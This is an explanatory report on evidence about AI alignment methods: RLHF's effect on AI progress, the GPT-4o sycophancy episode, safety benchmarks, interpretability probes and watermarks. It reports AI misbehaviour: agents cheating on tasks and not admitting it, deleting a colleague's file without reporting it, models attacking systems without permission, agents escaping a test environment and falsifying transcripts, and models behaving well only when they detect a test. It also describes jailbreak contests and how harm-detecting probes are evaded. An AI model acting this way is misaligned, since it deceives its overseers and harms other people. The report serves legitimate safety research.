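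Habryka and Christiano tried to estimate how much sooner all this would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so his figure of $10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size, and thought it would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year.

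Habryka's estimate was higher for two reasons. He expected the money that ChatGPT attracted to go more directly towards AGI than most spending on AI, and guessed that each dollar would matter three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

| Whose estimate | What it measures | How much sooner AGI would arrive |
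|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8–16 weeks |

Comparing "a few days" with "16 weeks" exaggerates the disagreement, because one figure is for a single researcher's work and the other for a whole product. For ChatGPT itself, Christiano's highest estimate is half Habryka's lowest.

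None of these figures is an estimate for RLHF alone. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF accounted for at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF, which implies that RLHF's own effect was very small. All the numbers are guesses, and Christiano called the one about his own work a wild guess. Another participant thought that the major companies were investing closer to $50 billion in total. If so, either $10 billion was a much bigger share of the total than Habryka supposed, or ChatGPT had attracted less than $10 billion.

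Judging whether the adoption of RLHF is evidence of progress in alignment does not require settling the number of weeks. Both men accepted that RLHF makes AI systems more useful, and a company will want a more useful product whether or not the method also helps with work that people can't check. Suppose that 95% of AI companies would adopt RLHF if it helped with such work, and 90% would adopt it if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so learning that a company had adopted RLHF would raise the probability that it helps with such work from 50% to just over 51%.

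### What would have happened without RLHF

Christiano and Habryka disagreed most about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought that OpenAI could have trained ChatGPT nearly as successfully with supervised training, which uses examples of good conversations. He had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained this way and a later one trained with RLHF, and the differences were real but modest. Habryka replied that good examples are laborious to write and give developers less control over what a model must avoid.

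Another participant suggested how both could be partly right. Supervised training may be almost as good as RLHF at producing good answers but much worse at preventing bad ones. A company might well refuse to release a chatbot because of a few appalling answers, even if its average answer was fine, so a modest difference in average score could have a large commercial effect.

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and it became hostile to some users. Habryka took this as a test of the question, relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained the chatbot, internally named Sydney, without RLHF. In his opinion, RLHF was the reason ChatGPT was commercially viable and Sydney was not.

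Sydney was weak evidence for this. It often repeated itself, which two earlier models trained without RLHF did not do, so Microsoft may simply have trained it badly. It also drew on search results, and some users put text on the web to influence it, which nobody could do to ChatGPT at the time. Outsiders could only guess how Microsoft had trained it.

Contractors clearly preferred InstructGPT to a model trained only to imitate good examples, and developers of open models who tried to do without RLHF later adopted it or something similar. This is the better evidence, and it means Habryka was probably right that supervised training was a noticeably worse substitute, at least for the qualities customers can see.

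Christiano also argued that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF. He named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done this or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced because Schulman also cared about safety. He wanted to see a team with no ties to Christiano's circle do it, and the only other laboratory he counted as having set up RLHF was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. Habryka put the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was about two and a half years, which slightly strengthens his case.

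If Christiano was right about this, he deserves less blame for speeding up AI but also less credit for RLHF. If a commercial team was about to develop RLHF anyway, alignment researchers gained only a head start. Christiano accepted this, and said the value of doing the work early was that people could start on the next problem sooner.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A company that adopts RLHF can easily observe whether people like a model's answers, but this can badly mislead it, as OpenAI learned in April 2025. Over 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that millions of people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

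OpenAI explained its mistake with the GPT-4o update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

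In OpenAI's usual checks before release, the update did well on standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update.

A trial that measures approval is almost useless for detecting flattery, because flattery can raise the score. Suppose 80% of frank models and 90% of flattering ones would do well in such a trial. A good result would then make it slightly more likely that the model was flattering. OpenAI's trial measured much the same kind of approval that had helped to cause the problem.

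OpenAI noticed the flattery within a few days, so companies can detect some failures of this kind once many people use a model. But the flattery was blatant, and if it had been subtler, OpenAI might have been no more able to notice the problem than the doctors who prescribed compression stockings were to notice theirs.

The episode isn't a fair test of RLHF in general, because millions of people pressing a button give much cruder feedback than trained raters who compare answers carefully. OpenAI also said that the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. But the episode does show that a model's behaviour can get worse while users' approval of it rises. OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when users reacted well.

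### Limits that researchers knew about in 2023

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) had warned of this two years earlier. It divided the method's problems into tractable ones, which better practice could fix, and fundamental ones, which no form of RLHF could fully overcome. One of the fundamental problems was that reward models learn what people approve of, which is not always what benefits them.

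In one example, trainers wanted a robot hand to grasp an object but judged its progress from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked to the trainers like reaching for it. More raters would not have helped, because they would all have seen the same images.

Developers usually test a reward model by training a language model on it and asking people to rate the results. Casper and colleagues pointed out that the training and the test both depend on human approval, so they tend to fail together. The same problem applies to treating the adoption of RLHF as evidence that it works, since customers also judge a chatbot mostly by whether they like its answers.

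Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another. Suppose raters always value a plain answer at 1 point. They value a subtler answer at 10 points when they notice its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The subtler answer is worth 4 points on average, but the plain one wins 60% of the comparisons, so a model trained on those comparisons will learn to give plain answers.

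Most of the fundamental limits still hold. People still struggle to judge difficult work. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, raters missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. Developers have since avoided this problem in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but that doesn't help with advice whose effects nobody will see for years. A single reward score still can't represent people who want different things. Raters agreed with one another or with researchers only 63–77% of the time in the studies that the survey covers, and training on a single score mostly ignores the minority.

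Cost is the limitation of RLHF that has eased most. The survey described an unavoidable trade-off between the cost and quality of human feedback, and AI systems now supply much of the feedback cheaply. But an AI judge trained on human preferences may miss the same problems as the people it replaced.

Casper and colleagues considered it unclear how much of models' sycophancy RLHF caused, since models without it were sycophantic too. They thought RLHF was useful and that developers should combine it with safety measures that fail in different ways.

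### Whether safety scores measure safety

Companies can also point to benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. A higher score on a safety benchmark looks like better evidence of alignment than customer satisfaction. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether such scores measure anything more than a model's general ability.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general capability in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's 12 results into one capability score, giving more weight to the benchmarks that best separated the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by performance on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

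For example, suppose that four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 for safety. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 2, so the correlation is

1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8, or 80%

A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are exactly opposite. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68%, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another test of capability.

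| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, scored by an AI judge | 79% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two models' answers people prefer | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
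| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely correlated with general capability. They warned that this could lead to safetywashing, which means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. For example, a company could train a larger model, report a higher score for truthfulness and describe this as safety research. They thought companies often do this to look good, especially under pressure from the public or regulators.

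The results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena matter most for RLHF, because both are meant to measure what people prefer, and RLHF trains models to satisfy those preferences. A high score on either could come from better alignment or simply from a more capable model. More capable models were, by contrast, more sycophantic, so developers could not count on bigger models to fix sycophancy.

Critics objected that a correlation across models may reflect the history of AI more than it reflects the benchmark. Newer models are usually more capable and have usually had more safety training, so safety scores could rise with capability because the safety training worked. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing models with unusual amounts of safety training.

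Ren and colleagues partly answered this by also testing 27 base models, which have had only their initial training on text. The correlation with capability was still 64% for MT-Bench and 70% for TruthfulQA. Extra safety training can't explain these correlations, because base models have had none, but it may explain why the figures for chat models were higher. They acknowledged that their correlations depended on the models they chose and might change as training methods did, and recommended rechecking them regularly.

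The correlations also don't show that RLHF achieved nothing. Contractors preferred even a small InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3, so preference scores reflect training as well as capability. To separate the two, researchers have to compare the same model before and after training, as Ouyang and colleagues did, rather than different companies' models on a leaderboard.

### How trained models behaved in late 2026

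More direct evidence comes from tests of what models do when they could get away with misbehaving. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

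Cheating rates varied widely between models. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Among Google's models, the rate was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently make cheating rare, at least in scenarios like these.

Neither the low rates nor the high ones can be attributed to RLHF, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all using it by 2023, and the rates for Google's models alone differ almost eightfold. A model may learn to cheat from any imperfect reward, including one that a program calculates, and companies don't disclose enough about their training for outsiders to tell which part of it caused the differences.

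A model that behaves well in one setting may behave badly in another. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that did best in Gray Swan's test. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reports that in simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without permission more often than two older OpenAI models did. To see what the model would attempt, the institute had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. OpenAI may have corrected this behavior before it released GPT-6.2 Astra, or the two tests may measure different things.

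The institute had also tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks that summer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. A company that relied on its model's own account of a task would therefore have missed some of the cheating.

People can also still get around a model's safeguards, a problem that Casper and colleagues considered tractable in 2023. In a public contest Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages trying to make models misbehave, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 participants (26%) ever succeeded, even though the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. The safeguards stopped most people but not the most skilled or persistent. RLHF is only one of the methods companies use to build these safeguards.

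In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was explaining his team's new priorities, so he had some reason to stress problems that its work might solve. But a company has little to gain from publicizing the weaknesses of its own training, and his remark fits the misgeneralization that Casper and colleagues had listed as a fundamental limit. He was writing about alignment training as a whole, of which RLHF is one part.

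Lindsey also reported that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take. Such failures are becoming harder to catch by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so its developers increasingly need to look at what happens inside it.

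## Interpretability between the laboratory, the product and biology

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. In principle, it could reveal that a model is misbehaving even when its answers and written reasoning look innocent. But companies have made little use of it in their products, and in 2025 one of the field's leading teams, at Google DeepMind, took the shortage of practical results as a reason to change direction.

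According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence published in February, almost all leading models go through adversarial training, in which developers write inputs designed to make a model misbehave and train it to handle them properly. Interpretability and formal verification, by contrast, had seen little use in production. Chip makers rely on formal verification, but nobody can yet apply it to a large AI model.

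These rates of use don't show which method works best. Attackers still regularly find ways around adversarial training, which mainly protects against the kinds of failure developers already know about. A more serious criticism in the same review is that nobody had shown interpretability could compete with other ways of evaluating models.

### Two ways to read a model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them through many layers. Its developers can see every number but don't know what most of them mean. The most ambitious aim of interpretability research is to reverse-engineer the whole process, so that people could explain how a model arrives at an answer. This could help with the part of alignment that RLHF doesn't solve, because people could check a model's reasons when they can't judge its work.

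The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads activations to detect a property, such as a harmful request. To build one, researchers run the model on many prompts that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and record the activations. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

P(harmful) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + b)

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the activations and σ is the function that reward models use to turn a score into a probability. If the activations are 3 and 4, the weights are 2 and −1, and b is 0, the score is 2 and the probability is 88%. A real probe reads thousands of numbers at once.

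A probe finds only the concepts its builders choose to look for, so researchers also wanted a tool that would list the concepts a model uses without anyone having to guess them first. They could not identify these concepts by looking at single neurons, the model's basic units, because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to solve this problem. An SAE is a second network that learns a large set of "features", each of which is a direction in the space of activations. It tries to rebuild every activation from as few features as possible, typically by minimizing

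loss = (error in rebuilding the activation)² + λ × (sum of the features' strengths)

where λ sets the price of using features. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the SAE has three features: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C rebuild the activation exactly, but the first has a total strength of 7 and the second only 5, so the SAE learns to use C alone. Researchers then look at the texts that activate C most strongly. If these are all about contracts, they label it a feature for legal language.

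### How sparse autoencoders did on practical tasks

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. It judged them mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. The SAEs became more accurate but never rebuilt the activations perfectly, and the researchers could not say what they learned about the model from a smaller error.

Researchers learned more about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) when they tested them on a practical task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in kinds of prompts that differed from the training examples. The team expected a classifier built from a few understandable features to handle unfamiliar prompts better, but it did worse than an ordinary linear probe, which also needed very little compute.

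Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a peer-reviewed study. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at first looked promising for finding misleading patterns and poor-quality data, but simple methods could do about as well. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers wrote that they had wanted SAEs to outperform other methods and had repeatedly misread good results until they looked hard for a strong baseline.

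The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both. But researchers who had put a lot of work into SAEs had little reason to exaggerate the method's failures. Their evidence was also much better than a lack of uptake, because they tried to use SAEs and could see when they didn't help, like the Amgen scientists who tried to confirm cancer research before building on it.

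SAEs did have some successes. Researchers used them to find that models represent whether they can recall facts about a particular person or thing, although nobody had trained the SAEs to detect this. The team concluded that SAEs were good at finding unexpected things, but that researchers who already know what to look for should collect examples and train a probe. It cut back its work on SAEs because it thought the field had invested too much in them.

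### Judging research by a chosen task

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a wider change in the team's approach. The team was disappointed with progress towards reverse-engineering models, both its own and others', and would now aim for partial understanding that helps make advanced AI safe. Each project would need a "proxy task", a measurable test on today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. Researchers would try the simplest methods first.

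The team's main example came from Anthropic, and Nanda also opened his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with it. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers used the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented "this is a test". When they subtracted that direction from the activations as the model ran, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this simple method, although researchers had hoped SAEs would find clean directions for concepts.

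The 8% is an imprecise measure of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, because the direction might have included other concepts whose removal caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind considered this unlikely here but thought researchers should always check for it. Even so, Anthropic learned that a perfect score was misleading, which it could not have learned from the score itself.

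The team acknowledged that, under the new approach, researchers may improve a score without getting closer to the real goal. For example, a lie detector could do very well on a test by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss a model that plans its lies more carefully. The team's answer was to keep looking for ways a task could differ from the real goal, and to replace the task when it did.

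One commenter thought this would be harder than it sounds, because some simple tricks for getting a model to reveal a secret work only on models that haven't learned about them. He preferred to build artificial models that resemble future ones, for example by teaching them about the tricks. Nanda agreed that such models were useful for testing a specific prediction, but doubted that people would discover much by exploring them freely.

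Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected instead that people can almost never say in advance how a major discovery will prove useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them. He worried that researchers who keep asking what will be useful within ten years will avoid deep questions.

The team granted that this might be true and wanted part of the field to keep following its curiosity. But it thought too many interpretability researchers already did so, because they enjoy that kind of work. In its view, researchers could explore freely for about two weeks without naming a use, then look for a task on which their discovery helped. If they couldn't find one, they should usually move on. Rohin Shah, also of Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the great majority of progress in the world comes from incremental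 work.

Ngo is right about some of the most important discoveries. Group theory took about a century to become useful in physics, and it would have failed any two-week check. But someone willing to wait a century can't tell in the meantime which theories will become useful and which are dead ends. The team also thought highly capable AI might arrive within two to five years, in which case very slow research would come too late to make it safe.

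### The probes in Gemini

The following month, the team described probes it had developed to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). The findings guided Google's deployment of such probes in customer-facing versions of Gemini, its main AI model.

A company can already use a second language model to check whether each request is harmful, but this may double the cost of running the service. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much because it reuses activations that the first model computes anyway.

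The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) and averages the scores. If ten harmful tokens score 9 each and 99,990 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is −0.999, so the probe lets the prompt through. In the team's tests, such a probe missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long prompts.

The probe the team chose calculates a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest as its score, which would be 9 in the example. It missed only 3% of the harmful requests in long prompts. But taking the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many places where something might look suspicious. One design the team tried flagged 82% of such prompts.

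Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with Gemini models that read and judged each request. They combined all kinds of mistakes into one error rate that weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Method | Combined error | False alarms on ordinary short requests | Plainly harmful short requests missed | Disguised harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
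| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 33.9% |
| Chosen probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 11.4% | 41.8% |
| Simple averaging probe | 6.18% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 47.6% |

The chosen probe performed almost as well as the two larger models overall, and the differences between them are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. It did much worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash on the requests in the last column, which another AI model had rewritten to hide their purpose.

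False alarms matter so much because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are plainly harmful. The probe would catch about 91 of them, but at a false alarm rate of 0.7% it would also flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Only 1.3% of the flagged requests would be attacks, so Google could not sensibly refuse every flagged request.

The team combined the two methods, using the probe alone when its score was very low or very high and sending uncertain cases to a larger model. With about 8% of requests sent to the larger model, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone. In another comparison, a combination beat Gemini 2.5 Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost.

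Kramár and colleagues stated that their techniques do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google can notice false alarms more easily than missed attacks, because customers will complain if a probe blocks their ordinary programming work, but a successful attacker won't report the failure. Google's continued use of the probes would therefore be good evidence that they are cheap to run and seldom annoy customers, but weaker evidence that they stop skilled attackers.

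Google's own researchers built the probes, just as OpenAI's researchers had developed RLHF, so Google was not an outside adopter in the usual sense. But a method has to meet a much higher standard in a product than in a paper, and the team had to solve problems, such as very long prompts, that earlier researchers could ignore.

### Detection without understanding

The probes are a clear practical success, but they have brought researchers only slightly closer to reverse-engineering a model. They show that Gemini's activations contain information about whether a request is harmful, in a form that a small classifier can detect, but not how Gemini produces or uses that information. Google had good reason to deploy a fairly accurate detector that takes little compute, whether or not anybody understood why it worked.

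The probe is also one of the field's oldest tools. Researchers introduced linear probes in 2016, years before the main work on SAEs. The improvements for Gemini mostly concern how to combine the scores of many tokens.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) illustrates the difference between detecting a concept and knowing what it does. Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that responded to the word "green" and looked almost identical by the usual tests. Suppressing the first did not change the answer, while suppressing the second changed it from green to red.

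The first feature turned out to be about the colour codes that programmers use. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue. A detector built on either feature would have recognized "green", but only an experiment could show which one the model was using.

Such mistakes seem to be common. The researchers collected ten groups of similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the model's answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to rank the features by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual descriptions and 0.355 when it was also told what each feature connects to. Anthropic presented these results as preliminary, and ten groups are very few.

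### Audits and investigations

Since the February review, companies have used interpretability more to examine models than to run them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) described a tool that Anthropic used to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in ordinary words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The more accurately the second copy rebuilds the activation, the more information the description must contain.

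With this tool, Anthropic found cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so a fluent description could still be wrong, and Anthropic confirmed its findings with other methods. In a separate test, AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it at working out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned.

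Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its priorities much as Google DeepMind's did. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts, but now gave more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of that work is finding out why Claude misbehaved in real incidents, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

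Other investigators have had to work without interpretability. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had done and written. METR found that the agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

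*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that neither METR's 91-page report nor OpenAI's 51-page report mentions interpretability. This suggests that reading a model's activations was not yet a routine part of investigating a serious incident. It is only weak evidence that interpretability tools would have failed, because METR could not run the main model involved and so had no chance to try them.

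Some researchers think the field gave up on its ambitious aim too soon. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons looked confusing largely because of fixable flaws in an early image model and in the tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer made sense, but 99–100% were easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models can also be described briefly and their behaviour predicted.

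If this is right, the failure of SAEs was a failure of one tool, and reverse-engineering has much better prospects than Google DeepMind thought. Nick Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and both works come from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability technology. OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. These talks show commercial interest, but OpenAI could want the company's staff or tools even if the hypothesis is wrong.

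### A possible blood signal for Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire has also applied interpretability to biology, where researchers hope to learn something new from a model. In January 2026, the company's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* announced a result from its study of Pleiades, a model that another company, Prima Mente, had trained on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes a cell uses.

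Blood contains short fragments of DNA, many of them from dying cells. Prima Mente used the model Pleiades to predict from these fragments whether a person had Alzheimer's disease. The samples came from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed. Researchers already suspected that DNA methylation differed in people with the disease, and Goodfire expected the model to rely on it.

Goodfire used both of the field's main tools, probes and SAEs. Probes showed that the model's activations contained information about each fragment's methylation and length. An SAE then helped to show which information mattered for the prediction. Nine features, all closely related to length, accounted for most of the prediction. Google DeepMind still recommended SAEs for this kind of open-ended search.

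To test the idea without the large model, Goodfire took seven measurements of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidates. It kept the 11 that predicted the disease most consistently and built a simple classifier from them. It then tested this classifier on a separate group of 25 people and built similar classifiers from two kinds of signal that other researchers had proposed.

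| Signal | Score in the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Which cells the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The score is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen patient as more likely to have the disease than a randomly chosen person without it, so guessing gives 0.5. If 12 of the 25 people were patients, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of one patient and one person without the disease, and a score of 0.78 would mean ranking the patient higher in about 122 of them.

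This is a promising lead but far from a medical test. With only 25 people, the confidence intervals overlap too much to establish that fragment length works better than methylation. Goodfire acknowledged that length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The second group differed from the first in age, method of diagnosis and possibly sample handling, which makes success there somewhat more impressive.

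The classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease, scoring 0.51. Goodfire took this as evidence that the signal might be specific to Alzheimer's, but it could also mean that the classifier doesn't work well on data from other sources. The company said tests in larger groups were under way.

Larger tests can settle whether fragment length predicts the disease, regardless of how Goodfire came to suspect that it does. They will provide much less evidence about how well anyone understands Pleiades, just as mathematicians could prove string theorists' curve counts without learning whether strings exist. If the tests confirm the signal, that would still be good evidence that interpretability can help scientists choose what to investigate.

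Biologists have better ways to check features from protein models, because decades of experiments have shown what many parts of proteins do. In 2025 Elana Simon and James Zou of Stanford University reported in *Nature Methods* that SAEs had found features in a protein model that matched known binding sites and structural patterns. Some features also pointed to labels that seemed to be missing from protein database entries, and other biologists can look these up or test them.

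Alignment researchers have no such database of what a language model intends. They can partly make up for this by training a model to have a secret goal and asking colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. Google DeepMind praised one such exercise but noted that the colleagues could search training documents that included some obviously suspicious ones. Researchers can't count on finding such documents when a model develops a goal by accident.

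## Watermarks for AI-written text

Companies had a commercial reason to adopt RLHF, because customers preferred chatbots trained with it. A text watermark is a hidden pattern that lets someone with the right software tell that a chatbot probably wrote a passage. It doesn't help the person using the chatbot, who may well prefer not to have it, and mostly benefits teachers, editors and readers. OpenAI had a working watermark by about 2023 and held it back, while Google put one into its Gemini chatbot in 2024. The techniques were similar in principle, so comparing the two companies' decisions can help show whether some safety research goes unused because it puts the adopter at a disadvantage.

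### How the pattern gets into the text

A language model picks each word from several candidates, normally using a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with either "overcast" or "grey". With a watermark, a secret key influences the choice. The software combines the key with the last few words to mark about half of all possible next words as favoured, and the model picks favoured words slightly more often than it would by chance. The favoured half changes from place to place in the text, so readers don't notice the watermark.

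Anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words that a person wrote without the key, about 100 will match it by chance. Suppose a detector finds 130. The z-score measures how unusual this is, in standard deviations:

z = (130 − 100)/√(200 × ½ × ½) = 30/7.07 ≈ 4.2

Only about one ordinary text in 70,000 would have 130 matches or more. A text four times as long with the same share of matches would have a z-score of about 8.5, because the excess over the expected number of matches grows faster with length than the chance variation does.

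Short texts give much weaker evidence. Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) describes a 55-word paragraph in which only eight words could easily have been different, and a hypothetical result where seven of them match the key. About one unmarked paragraph in 28 would match as well by chance, which is far too many for a teacher to accuse a student on this evidence.

Google's method, SynthID-Text, favours some words without making the model use any word more often overall. In its simplest form, the model draws two candidates with its usual probabilities. The software keeps the one that the key favours, or picks at random if the key favours both or neither. Two different words give a ¾ chance that at least one is favoured, and two copies of the same word give ½, so

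expected share of matches = ¾ − c/4

where c is the chance that both draws produce the same word. If c is 0.4, the share is 65%, or 130 words in 200. After "2 + 2 =" only one answer will do, so c is close to 1 and the share falls to 50%, the same as in ordinary text. Watermarks are therefore weak in mathematics, code and lists of facts.

Editing weakens a watermark by more than the share of words changed, because whether a word counts as a match depends on the words before it as well as the key. Suppose it depends on the previous four words, and somebody changes a quarter of the words at random. The chance that a word and the four before it are all unchanged is 0.75⁵, or 24%. In the example, the excess would fall from 30 matches to about 7 and the z-score to about 1, which about one in six ordinary texts would reach.

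### The watermark OpenAI held back

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed in 2022 the general approach that Google and Anthropic now use. In the summer of 2023, OpenAI and Google promised the White House that they would develop ways, such as watermarks, to tell users when AI had generated something, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's text watermark had been ready for about a year. Internal documents called it "99.9% effective", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans*. Releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a highly accurate ChatGPT text detector but won't release it* (2024).

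Willison (2024), a software developer, thought two surveys from April 2023 were the key to understanding the delay. In the first, which OpenAI commissioned, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the second, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not. People don't always do what they say they will in surveys, but if even a tenth of this group had, nearly 3% of users would have used ChatGPT less.

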